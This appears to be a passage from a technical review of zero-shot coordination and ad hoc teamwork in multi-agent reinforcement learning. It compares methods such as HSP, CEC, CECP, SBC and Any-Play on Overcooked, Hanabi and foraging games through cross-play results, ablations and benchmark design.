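The researchers also tested MAZE-T, which replaces MAZE's action-by-action diversity bonus with TrajeDi's trajectory diversity. Averaging the reported scores over the four kitchens gives:

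| Unseen partner | TrajeDi | MAZE-T | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 26.6 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Self-play agent | 112.4 | 138.9 | 129.4 |
| Agent from a separate MAZE run | 171.7 | 247.3 | 261.2 |
| Imitator of human players | 51.2 | 85.0 | 91.8 |

MAZE-T did about as well as MAZE, and both beat TrajeDi on average with every type of partner. TrajeDi and MAZE-T measure diversity in the same way, so most of the improvement must come from the rest of the method: separate roles, changing pairs, the archive or voting.

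In other ablations on the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, giving each role its own policy raised the score with a MAZE-trained partner from 213.8 to 310.5, but the score with the human imitator only rose from 38.5 to 43.5. Adding random pairing raised the score with the imitator to 101.3. Separate policies thus made the agents more capable, but they needed to train with a variety of partners to work well with the imitator. Adding the diversity bonus without changing the pairs raised the score with the imitator to 82.5, but did not improve the average ranking across all kitchens and partners.

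Voting also explains part of the improvement. Across the four kitchens, individual MAZE learners averaged 79.3 with the imitator, so voting accounts for about a third of MAZE's lead over TrajeDi. With self-play partners, individual learners averaged 110.8, slightly less than TrajeDi. A fairer test of the two-pool design would give TrajeDi a separate policy for each role and let several of its learners vote.

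Training a separate policy for each agent may sometimes be enough to prepare agents for unseen teammates. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) studied teams of drones that chase targets and observers that help to spot them, with different observations and actions for each type. When paired with an unseen type of teammate, agents that each learned their own policy with the same teammates averaged 129.4, while agents that also practised with teammates trained by other algorithms averaged 174.5. The difference was not statistically significant, but scores varied so much between games that the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit. Rotating teammates also tripled the total amount of training. Agents trained only with the same teammates scored about as well with those teammates (125.1) as with unseen ones, so this game may not depend much on conventions.

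### Partners with private rewards

A partner with the same abilities as the learner may still have a different goal. Yu and colleagues built a kitchen where onion and tomato soup are worth the same, but tomatoes are further away. Every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play pool learned to make only onion soup. When a new partner started a tomato soup, the learner added onions, which made the soup worthless.

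Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each training partner a private reward. If R is the game's own reward, and φₖ counts how often event k happens at a given step, the two players in a training pair maximise different returns:

- The temporary teammate maximises the expected sum of R.
- The biased partner maximises the expected sum of R_w = Σₖ wₖφₖ, where the weights wₖ are random.

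In the onion-only kitchens, for example, placing an onion in a pot can have a weight of −10, 0 or 10, and serving soup can have a weight of −10 or 0. A partner with a weight of 10 for placing onions and −10 for serving would fill the pots but leave serving to its teammate. Delivered orders can also count towards the private reward. The listed values allow 216 combinations of weights.

Yu and colleagues trained 36 biased partners and recorded how often each event happened in their games. They kept 18 whose counts clearly differed and added 18 partners trained on the game's own reward. The final learner trained with this pool to maximise the game's reward. A larger pool, without similar partners filtered out, gave worse results in two of the three kitchens they tested.

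With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, the HSP learner scored 277.9, while learners from the other methods scored between 15.6 and 23.3. With the partner trained to imitate human players, HSP had only a small advantage in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen and none in the other two. This partner's behaviour varied less than that of the people whose games it had learned from, so it was a poor test of unusual preferences.

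Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 people and divided them among five kitchens. After playing freely, the players preferred the HSP agents. When asked to score as high as possible, they did about equally well with all agents in the two simplest kitchens. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, they averaged 382.5 with HSP agents and at most 323.5 with the others, partly because HSP agents used the middle pot more.

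Yu and colleagues proved that a suitable private reward can produce any fixed way of choosing actions from the current state. The proof allows any reward function, but their program searches only weighted sums of events that a designer has listed. The proof also doesn't cover partners that adapt as they learn about their teammate. Training with varied private rewards does not guarantee success with partners that have new ones. When Powell and colleagues tested HSP with partners trained on other combinations of event rewards, it scored 26.8, 14.8 and 24.9 in three kitchens, about the same as a single TrajeDi learner.

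### When working alone is better

HSP assumes that cooperation is always worthwhile, even if the partner has unusual preferences. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, drop this assumption. They define the goals worth pursuing as

G* = G_learner ∩ (G_teammates ∪ G_solo).

The learner should pursue a goal only if the goal rewards it and either a teammate shares the goal or the learner can reach it alone. In one version of the corner game, each player earns 1 for meeting in some corners and 0 for meeting in others, and can earn 0.2 by going to the centre alone. If the learner earns 1 only in the top-left corner and its teammate earns 1 only in the top-right, the learner should go to the centre. If both earn 1 in the top-left corner, they should meet there.

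The learner can go wrong by choosing a goal that gives it no reward, waiting for help that won't come, or settling for a solo goal when its teammate would have helped with a better one. Average return alone does not distinguish these mistakes, so Taylor-Davies and colleagues also recorded which goals the agents chose.

The GRILL method separates choosing a goal from reaching it. A network first learns from recorded games played by hand-written agents. It groups stretches of play by the goal the agents seem to be pursuing and learns to imitate the actions in each group. Reinforcement learning then trains a second policy to choose among these goals. The best choice of goal depends on who else is playing, but the way to reach it does not, so the first network can be used with any teammate.

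In a version of Level-Based Foraging with three types of fruit, GRILL chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time and earned much higher returns than three other methods, though it missed chances to cooperate slightly more often than they did. In the corner game, its advantage was small when the players' goals overlapped, and every method did worse when the goals did not overlap. The hand-written agents could already collect fruit, so some of GRILL's advantage may come from having good examples to imitate.

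The agents also saw a noisy signal of their teammate's goals. Adding a network that predicted the teammate's actions increased returns in the foraging game by 5.5% when the signal was fairly clear, 95.2% when it was very noisy and 142.6% when there was no signal. Modelling a teammate therefore helps most when the learner can't observe the teammate's goals directly. All these experiments had only one teammate and let the learner see the whole game.

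### Teams with several outsiders

In N-agent ad hoc teamwork, a learning program controls only N of a team's M players, and N can change from game to game. *Shapley Machine* (2025) identifies two difficulties: the uncontrolled teammates may behave in unfamiliar ways, and their number varies. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) handles the varying number with a transformer, a network that processes sequences of different lengths, which chooses the controlled agents' actions one after another.

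*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what information to give the critic during training. A critic is a network that predicts the return, and the prediction is used to check whether an action did better than expected. Earlier methods gave the critic only the controlled agents' histories. McAlinden and colleagues added the histories of the uncontrolled teammates. The final policies don't need this information, because the critic is used only during training.

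They illustrate the benefit with a game in which two controlled and four uncontrolled players each output 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if all six match. In half the games, each uncontrolled player outputs 0 with probability 0.9. In the other half, each outputs 1 with probability 0.75. If the controlled players both output 0 in 80% of rounds and both output 1 in the rest, their average reward per round is 0.52 with the first group and 0.07 with the second. A critic with no information about the other players predicts 0.30 in both cases, so it attributes low rewards to the action when the cause is a bad match of teammates. Adding the teammates' histories to the critic's input cuts the variance of the training signal for outputting 0 from 0.221 to 0.124.

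The extra information doesn't always help. If the controlled players output 0 in only 20% of rounds, it increases the variance for that action, but it never made the final results worse in the experiments. In a hunting game where catching a stag takes at least two players, it improved one method's returns with all four types of uncontrolled teammate, and three of those improvements were significant. In a StarCraft battle, it significantly improved one method with all five types of unseen teammate but made no significant difference to another. The training and test teammates came from the same distribution, so these tests don't show how the agents would handle an entirely new kind of teammate.

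### Abilities the learner doesn't know

MAZE can train for unequal partners only if designers know the partner's abilities and can simulate them. If the player who handles only onions could in fact serve soup too, the learner would not have practised with such a partner. Roles are also fixed, so the researchers had to swap them and train again to create their MAZE-trained test partners. Each run covers only one kitchen. Every generation retests the archived partners with the current learners, so the method would not suit partners that arrive one at a time and then leave.

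Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to infer a partner's abilities from their behaviour. If a person leaves a heavy box for a household robot, the person may be unable to lift it or may have chosen another job. The robot needs to distinguish these cases, because a plan that has the person carry the box will fail if they can't lift it but could still work if they chose another job.

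One method describes a partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities. An action that requires a missing capability has no effect. After each task, the program samples possible lists, simulates how the team would have acted with each, and gives more weight to lists whose simulations match what happened. It then uses this estimate of the partner's capabilities to plan the next task, even if the goal is different. The method requires no pool of training partners.

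In simulation, the method recovered hidden capabilities after a few tasks and assigned fewer impossible actions. It was less reliable with people, who often didn't follow the planner's single best plan. Comparing each list with several plausible plans substantially improved the estimates in 225 recorded Overcooked games played by 15 people. The method still needs a known goal, a model of each task and a list of possible capabilities, so it cannot identify a limitation that the designer left out of that list.

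## Training on many tasks at once

Most of the methods described so far train and test the learner in the same layout, so only the partner is new. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, also changed the layout, testing Overcooked agents in 100 kitchens they had never seen. Learners trained with Fictitious Co-Play's pool of partners earned no reward in any of them, and neither did learners trained with E3T, a self-play method in which the partner sometimes acts at random. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents learn sequences of low-level actions, such as moving to the third cell from the left and pressing "interact", which stop working when the counters move.

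Training a new pool for every kitchen takes more compute as the number of kitchens grows. Jha and colleagues instead dropped the pool and varied the kitchen. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one policy by self-play over a distribution of tasks, maximising the average of J(π, π; m), the policy's self-play score in task m. The tasks share the same rules, actions and rewards, and differ only in where the objects and players start.

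*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) had earlier found that even a little variety in the environment made agents substantially more general. CEC is based on the stronger claim that varied tasks can also prepare an agent for new partners.

### Why a convention might stop paying

Jha and colleagues first tested the idea in a small grid game. Two players earn 3 points for every step they spend on different green squares, and they lose 1 point on every step. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far from both players, so "red goes up, blue goes down" is as good as the reverse, and separate self-play runs learn different plans.

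CEC moves the players and squares at the start of every game. Suppose red starts one step from the lower square and four from the upper, while blue starts two steps from the upper square and five from the lower. If red always goes up, the team needs five steps to get into position instead of two, and it scores 185 instead of 194 in a 100-step game. Over many random starts, a policy that picks the shorter assignment earns more than any fixed rule about which player goes up, so every training run rewards agents for learning that policy.

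This argument applies only to conventions that lower the score in some of the tasks. When both assignments take equally long, a habit such as "red goes up" doesn't lower the score, and different runs can still produce different habits.

The results fit this picture fairly well. In the fixed game, which CEC had not trained on, pairs of separately trained CEC agents scored 0.931, where a perfectly responsive agent would score 0.955. The two plans in that game are equally good, so the agents probably watched each other's first moves and adjusted. Jha and colleagues then added a second pair of target squares, which made four plans equally good. CEC's score fell to 0.404, still above the 0.251 of Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained on that exact task. Varying the starting positions clearly had not removed the difficulty of choosing among equally good plans.

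### Generating kitchens

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that builds a new kitchen in five steps:

1. It picks the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else.
2. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point where a player can reach them.
3. It adds more of these objects along the remaining walls.
4. It places the players at random, one on each side if a counter divides the room.
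5. It turns about half of the kitchens by 90 degrees and rejects any whose objects match a test kitchen.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Each method trained for 3 billion steps. CEC agents never trained in the five standard kitchens, but they scored higher in cross-play there than agents trained in those kitchens with self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. In Counter Circuit, where players circle a central counter, one self-play agent always went clockwise and another always went anticlockwise, and they struggled when paired, while a CEC agent could work with either.

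Eighty people then played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Teams with CEC agents scored significantly higher than teams with Fictitious Co-Play agents, but lower than teams with E3T agents, which had already trained in the kitchen being tested. People still rated the CEC agents as the most adaptable and least frustrating, and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that such adaptable agents lose points when the person follows a poor plan.

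These test kitchens were partly familiar to the agents, because CEC's generator reuses their walls. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) object in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* that CEC in effect trains on variations of the test. In their own benchmark, the generator knows nothing about the test kitchens and does not check whether a kitchen can be solved. Only a generator that learns which kitchens to build, combined with a larger type of policy network, achieved even partial success there. CEC's results therefore show that agents can handle rearranged objects in familiar rooms, but not that they can handle any new kitchen.

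### Unfamiliar states or clashing conventions?

CEC agents might also do well with strangers simply because they have practised in more situations. *OvercookedV2* tests this explanation without changing the layout. At ten points in training, the researchers let separately trained agents play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then trained only with itself, but started its games from these saved states. The agents saw the situations that strangers create without learning a shared convention.

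| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary self-play | Cross-play, self-play from saved states |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 |

Much of the cross-play failure in the original Overcooked therefore comes from agents reaching unfamiliar states, and training in varied kitchens also exposes them to more states. Training from saved states helped much less when the researchers let only one player see the recipe, because practice in more states doesn't teach an agent what an unfamiliar partner's signals mean. In that kitchen, where wrong deliveries lose points, agents trained this way scored 156 in self-play and −17 in cross-play.

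Results from Hanabi support the same conclusion. Each game starts with a freshly shuffled deck, so self-play agents train on a huge variety of starting states, yet they still formed the clashing hint conventions described earlier. CEC's success in Overcooked is good evidence that varied tasks make agents robust to unfamiliar states, but weaker evidence that they remove arbitrary conventions.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

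*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that varies partners and kitchens together. The researchers generated 6,000 small kitchens, checked that each could be solved, and gave priority to the pairs of partner and kitchen with the lowest returns. In a study with 20 people, their agent scored higher than three alternatives in four of five new kitchens, but not in the hardest. The partners were earlier copies of the learner, which the researchers acknowledge don't supply diverse strategies. They also note that the lowest-scoring pairs can be too hard to learn from, a problem that also affects prioritised sampling of partners.

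Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, uses separately trained partners instead. Six partners first learn by CEC's method, and copies of each are saved early, midway and late in training. The learner then plays with randomly chosen frozen copies in random kitchens.

Combining the two kinds of variety is difficult. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's random partner actions to CEC, its cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. CECP therefore gives the learner an extra task, predicting the next state of the game. The learner's network summarises the game so far in a list of numbers z, and training adds the loss

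−log p(sₜ₊₁ | z, aₜ),

where aₜ is the learner's own action and sₜ₊₁ is the next state. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so a good prediction requires z to contain information about the partner. Removing this task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

The benefit of the partner pool is clearest in a foraging game where two players earn a reward only while both stand on the same one of two goal squares. CEC agents coped well when the goals moved, but their scores dropped with new partners. When both the partners and the goal positions were new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents. Evidently, agents trained across many environments still formed different conventions.

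In kitchens too, CECP's training partners behaved differently from one another, although all had trained across generated kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some carried an onion clockwise and others anticlockwise. The average divergence between the partners' action choices in the five standard kitchens was 0.30, almost the same as the 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play partners trained in a single kitchen. Some of this divergence may be harmless, but two players who circle a narrow ring in opposite directions block each other.

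CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens and in 100 other new ones. In a study with 73 people, it also scored significantly higher than CEC and four methods trained in the test kitchens, and people rated it the most adaptable. The study did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC with people. The comparison with CEC also does not isolate the effect of any one change, because CECP adds partners, the prediction task and a great deal of training (3 billion steps for each of the six partners and for the learner).

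CECP agents adjusted to their partner's skill during a game. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to drop its onion in the nearer right pot, which the partner could then fill. With a weaker partner, it more often walked to the upper pot and completed that soup itself.

### Blocking states instead of building kitchens

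State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), by Kang and colleagues, needs no generator. It produces varied partners by penalising them for approaching certain states of the one original task. If s′ is the next state, a partner receives

r − α Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε),

where the sum runs over the blocked states s̃, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A partner that must avoid a state on its usual route has to find another way to finish the task.

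SBC trains two policies at the same time. The first receives information about which states are blocked and trains with copies of itself under the penalty. The second, the learner, trains on the ordinary reward without that information. The learner's partner is either a copy of itself or the first policy, with equal probability.

Blocking the only plate pile would produce a useless partner, so the program estimates how much blocking each state would reduce value, ΔV, and chooses which states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). The factor β rises from 0 to 1 during training. If blocking one state reduces value by 0.5 and blocking another reduces it by 3.5, the program is equally likely to block either at first, but about 20 times as likely to block the first by the end.

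In a test game, four agents start in the centre of a grid and must cover four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 together but 77 in cross-play. Fictitious Co-Play reached 236 in cross-play and SBC 957. Kang and colleagues also reported these cross-play scores in Overcooked:

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages |
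|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 | 499 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 | 479 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 | 251 |
| SBC | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 | 493 |

Without the blocked partners, SBC's score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. In a study with 40 people, SBC also had the highest scores in all five kitchens. But Kang and colleagues tuned its penalty settings separately for each kitchen, which gives it some advantage over methods run with their published settings.

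The table also casts doubt on whether varied kitchens can replace varied partners. CEC scored below Fictitious Co-Play in four of the five kitchens, whereas Jha and colleagues found that CEC scored higher on average. Fictitious Co-Play trained for 3 billion steps in their experiment and 30 million in this one, so the ranking may depend on how long the agents train. For a single known kitchen, a pool of partners may still work better.

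SBC trains a separate agent for each kitchen, and Kang and colleagues did not test these agents in new ones. On their hardware, training SBC for one kitchen took about two and a half hours, while a CEC run that covers all the generated kitchens took 44 hours. CEC therefore takes less training time for about 18 kitchens or more, though its scores are lower.

### The whole range of tasks must stay available

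CEC needs no partner pool, but someone must write a program that generates solvable tasks and varies the features that matter. This is fairly easy for kitchens on a grid and much harder for real homes. All the tasks must also fit the same network inputs and actions, and each new game may use any of them. CECP needs the generator and every frozen partner together. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* describes a method that creates partners during training, but this method also needs a generator if it is to select kitchens. SBC needs only the original task, stored states from earlier games and a way to measure the distance between those states.

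Jha and colleagues took trained CEC agents and continued self-play in one standard kitchen, without the other tasks, for 100 million steps, a thirtieth of the original training. The agents improved with new partners in that kitchen but lost some of their ability to cooperate in new kitchens.

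## Testing with unseen partners

A learner can score well in training only because it has learned its partners' habits. To find out whether it can cooperate with unfamiliar agents, researchers test it with held-out partners, which took no part in its training. The choice of these partners largely determines the result. If all of them fill pots and never serve, a learner that can only serve will appear to cooperate well.

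### Choosing the partners

Researchers have often built their own test partners, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. ZSC-Eval, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues released in 2024, provides a common set of partners for Overcooked. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues used it for a study in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They explain that candidate partners learn from random mixtures of rewards for events such as picking up a plate, much like the biased partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). The benchmark then keeps the group whose members differ most from one another.

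*JaxAHT*, released in September 2026, covers Level-Based Foraging, Overcooked and Hanabi. Some of its test partners follow hand-written rules, such as collecting food in a fixed order or waiting for the teammate to choose. Others come from self-play, BRDiv, CoMeDi and a related method, or from records of human play. For Level-Based Foraging, the developers collected 1,299 games played by 180 people.

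They also kept a third group of partners for tuning, which appeared in neither training nor the final test. They tried up to 140 settings for each method and game, and chose the setting that worked best with this group. Choosing by the final test scores would in effect have fitted the methods to the test partners.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose a test set has three partners, A, B and C. Researchers train one agent for each of them and then let every partner play with every agent. These average returns are invented:

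| | Agent trained for A | Agent trained for B | Agent trained for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Partner B | 60 | 180 | 100 |
| Partner C | 30 | 50 | 40 |

As in the BRDiv matrix, A and B score poorly with each other's agents, so a learner has to treat them differently. Partner C scores poorly with everyone, probably because it is unskilled.

The largest entry in each row is the best return that anyone has achieved with that partner. For C, it isn't on the diagonal: the agent trained for B does better with C than C's own agent does. Now suppose two learners take the test:

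| | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C | Average return | Average share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known return | 200 | 180 | 50 | | |
| Learner 1 | 100 | 90 | 45 | 78 | 63% |
| Learner 2 | 160 | 90 | 10 | 87 | 50% |

Learner 2 has the higher average return, but only because A can earn so much more than C. Learner 1 gets 90% of what C allows, and learner 2 gets 20%. ZSC-Eval therefore introduced a normalised score, which *JaxAHT* also uses. For n test partners μₖ, it is

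(1/n) Σₖ J(π, μₖ) / J(BR(μₖ), μₖ).

If the estimate of the best return in the denominator is too low, the score will be too high. If researchers had estimated C's best return from its own agent, learner 1 would have scored 45/40, or 113% of the estimated maximum. In the *JaxAHT* benchmark, some learners trained with many partners scored above 100%, even though the developers had already used the best result in each row as the estimate. This was probably because a skill learned with one partner helped with another. The developers then raised the estimates to the best returns they had seen.

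A matrix of returns can also make partners look more different than they are, because an agent trained for a single partner may fail even with a near-copy of that partner. To check for this, the developers trained a classifier to recognise each pair of partner and agent from its actions and observations. In the Overcooked kitchen they show, the pairs were mostly easy to tell apart.

### Partners from other algorithms

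Many papers test a method only in inter-seed cross-play, where the partner comes from another run of the same method. This is an easy test. If a method always produces players that pull the left lever, its self-play and cross-play scores are both perfect, but its players earn nothing with a stranger who pulls right.

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, separated the two kinds of cross-play. If π and π′ come from separate runs of algorithm α, and μ comes from any other algorithm in the test, then

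- cross-play within the algorithm is the average of J(π, π′)
- cross-play between algorithms is the average of J(π, μ).

They paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had each pair play 2,500 games. The table shows five of the algorithms. SAD was a widely used self-play method at the time, and card prediction is an extra training task. The last column averages only over partners from three methods not designed to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners.

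| Algorithm | Self-play | Within the algorithm | Between algorithms | With ordinary self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| The same, with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |

Off-Belief Learning trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed policy, at first a random one, had made them. Separate runs then reach the same policy, which explains why its first two scores are identical. Partners from other algorithms don't share that policy, and the score with them drops to 5.2. Other-Play raised the score between separate runs of the same algorithm from 17.7 to 22.1 but didn't improve the score between different algorithms. Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between the same-algorithm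 and different-algorithm scores was only 0.24.

Any-Play did best in the last two columns, but 7.4 points out of 25 is still poor. The scores also depend on which agents are in the test group, so scores from different groups are not comparable. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 used SAD, which gives an advantage to any algorithm whose agents happen to play well with SAD agents.

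### Does a more diverse pool help?

When *JaxAHT* gave all methods the same amount of compute, *ROTATE*, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first in at least one game. Fictitious Co-Play has no diversity objective, yet it performed about as well as methods designed to improve on it.

Hedayatian and colleagues tested the value of diversity more directly. They built an Overcooked pool with a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for good solutions that behave in different ways. The algorithm sorted teams by the number of onions they picked up, the number of plates they picked up and the number of ingredients they put in pots. Ten bins for each count gave 1,000 cells, and the algorithm looked for the highest-scoring team in each.

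They then trained five learners with the same method, one with this pool and one with each of four others, and tested them with ZSC-Eval's partners. The table gives averages over six kitchens. Skill variance measures how much the teams' scores differ, and event dispersion measures how widely their event counts are spread. The unseen-partner score is a share of the best return.

| Pool | Skill variance | Event dispersion | Loss from swapping partners | Score with unseen partners |
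|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The pool with the most varied behaviour produced the worst learner. Neither skill variance nor event dispersion predicted the unseen-partner score well, with rank correlations of 0.3 and −0.4 respectively.

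This doesn't mean that diversity does harm, because the quality-diversity pool also had by far the narrowest range of skill, and Strouse and colleagues had found that leaving unskilled partners out of a pool could halve a learner's score. The algorithm started from one trained agent and changed only the last layer of its network, which may have limited how differently the partners could play. Counts of onions and plates are also a poor measure of whether a partner needs a different response. ZSC-Eval trains its test partners in much the same way as HSP trains its pool, which may have helped HSP come first.

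Other experiments give better evidence about cause because they changed only one part of a method. Zhao and colleagues removed MEP's entropy bonus, and Szot and colleagues removed the classifier from Behavior Diversity Play. Both changes lowered scores with unseen partners. PopGen's worst-case score rose with a wider range of behaviours in its pool. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* also reports gains from a varied pool, but its method changed several things at once.

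The kind of diversity seems to matter more than the amount. Rahman and colleagues' BRDiv value, which reflects whether partners need different responses from the learner, predicted learners' later returns well. By contrast, event dispersion counts a partner that picks up ten onions as different from one that picks up two, even if the learner should respond to both in the same way.

### Can the learner tell its partners apart?

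Hedayatian and colleagues offer another explanation: a varied pool helps only if the learner can work out from a partner's actions how to respond. To test this, they let a learner play the first half of a game with training partner i and the second half with partner j. If Jᵢⱼ is the return from such a game, the loss from swapping is

Δᵢⱼ = Jᵢᵢ − Jᵢⱼ.

A learner that has adapted to its first partner should do worse when another takes over. If it earns 100 with one partner throughout and 70 after a swap, the drop in score, Δ, is 30. A learner that plays the same way with everyone should lose nothing on average, because each partner is swapped in as often as it is swapped out. The HSP learner lost the most from swaps and did best with unseen partners. The quality-diversity learner gained from swaps, so it had probably settled on one way of playing.

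Across the five pools, the rank correlation between this loss and the unseen-partner score was 0.7, but with so few pools, unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. Without the quality-diversity pool, the correlation falls to 0.4. A learner that adapts quickly to the second partner also loses little from the swap, so some of the best adapters would score poorly on this measure.

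Any-Play builds this idea into training. As in Behavior Diversity Play, a random number z tells the training partner which style of play to use. Here, though, the learner itself has to guess z, and both players receive

R + λ log q(z | o),

where R is the game's reward, q is the probability that the learner gives to the correct number after observing o, and λ sets the weight of the guess. The training partner therefore gains only from differences that the learner can notice.

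Whether a learner needs to identify its partner also depends on the game. The *JaxAHT* benchmark included two methods that train a learner to summarise its teammate's behaviour. One clearly helped in Overcooked, where a learner should fetch onions with one partner and deliver dishes with another. Neither helped in the foraging game, and both lowered scores in a small version of Hanabi, perhaps because learning to summarise interfered with learning to play.

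### When the partner is out of sight

A learner has less information about its partner when the partner keeps leaving its field of view. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, using kitchens where each player sees only a seven-by-seven window around itself. Their method, PIP, changes both the training partners and the learner.

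Like GAMMA and TALENTS, PIP generates partners from a model that compresses recorded play into a few numbers. When a player's view is narrow, two partners that behave differently can produce nearly the same observations, and the model confuses them. PIP first trains a teacher model on everything that either player could see. A second model then learns to produce similar numbers from one player's view alone.

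The learner has an extra network that predicts where its partner is and what the partner will do next. During training, the target for the location prediction combines the partner's true position with all the positions it could have reached since the learner last saw it. This discourages overconfident predictions.

The table gives average scores with 12 unseen partners. GOAT also generates partners from a learned model but looks for difficult ones.

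| Method | Open kitchen | Hallway | Passing over a counter | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 141.6 | 57.1 | 21.9 | 48.3 |
| MEP | 115.9 | 58.2 | 17.6 | 51.1 |
| GAMMA | 163.3 | 57.7 | 19.8 | 48.5 |
| GOAT | 165.5 | 61.5 | 19.0 | 77.3 |
| PIP | 249.0 | 78.1 | 25.4 | 125.8 |

In the TALENTS experiments, which used the same family of kitchens but with a full view, GAMMA scored over four times as much in the open kitchen and over seven times as much in the ring. The two studies may differ in other settings, but the restricted view probably caused much of the drop. PIP's lead is clear in every kitchen except the one with the counter, where it is within the margin of error.

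In the open kitchen, the improved partner model alone raised GAMMA's score from 163 to 182, and the prediction network alone raised it to 183. Together they raised it to 249. When Yang and colleagues blocked the network's predictions in a trained PIP agent, performance dropped most with the partners that spent the most time out of view. In a study with 66 people, teams with PIP scored higher than teams with GAMMA or GOAT, and participants ranked PIP first most often.

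Once trained, the learner needs only its own view, but training requires a record of the partner's positions and actions, including those the learner couldn't see. Yang and colleagues also trained a new pool, partner model and learner for each kitchen.

### Cross-play without a partner pool

The three-action game shows why a larger entropy bonus helped Forkel and colleagues make self-play agents from separate runs compatible in November 2025. Suppose the bonus keeps the players so random that each chooses action 1 and action 2 with the same probability p. Action 1 then earns an average of

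2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p,

and so does action 2. Action 3 always earns 1, so it becomes the most probable action. When the players stop acting randomly after training, they all choose it. In the experiment, this began to happen when the weight on the bonus was somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2.

For Hanabi, the researchers used a standard learning method and a network with memory. They compared a weight of 0.01 with 0.05, or 0.08 for five players, using four or five runs per setting:

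| Players | Cross-play, low bonus | Cross-play, high bonus | Self-play, high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

The best earlier cross-play score for two players was 24.30. Networks without memory needed a much larger bonus before their agents became compatible.

Forkel and colleagues proved that, with a large enough bonus, following the exact gradient leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action after every history. A first version also covered training in finite, noisy steps. The researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it, but they still expect the result to be true.

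The method can fail when a good plan requires a reliable partner. In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can stop for 1 point, send Bob a signal, or give up points to show him the animal. Bob earns the team 10 points for naming the animal correctly and loses 10 for a mistake. If showing him the animal deducts 3 points, it earns more on average than stopping as long as Bob is right more than 70% of the time. If it deducts 8, he has to be right more than 95% of the time. A large entropy bonus makes Bob too erratic to reach 95%, so Alice learns to stop for 1 point although a careful pair could earn 2. The same problem may explain the method's failure in Yokai, a game about keeping track of hidden cards.

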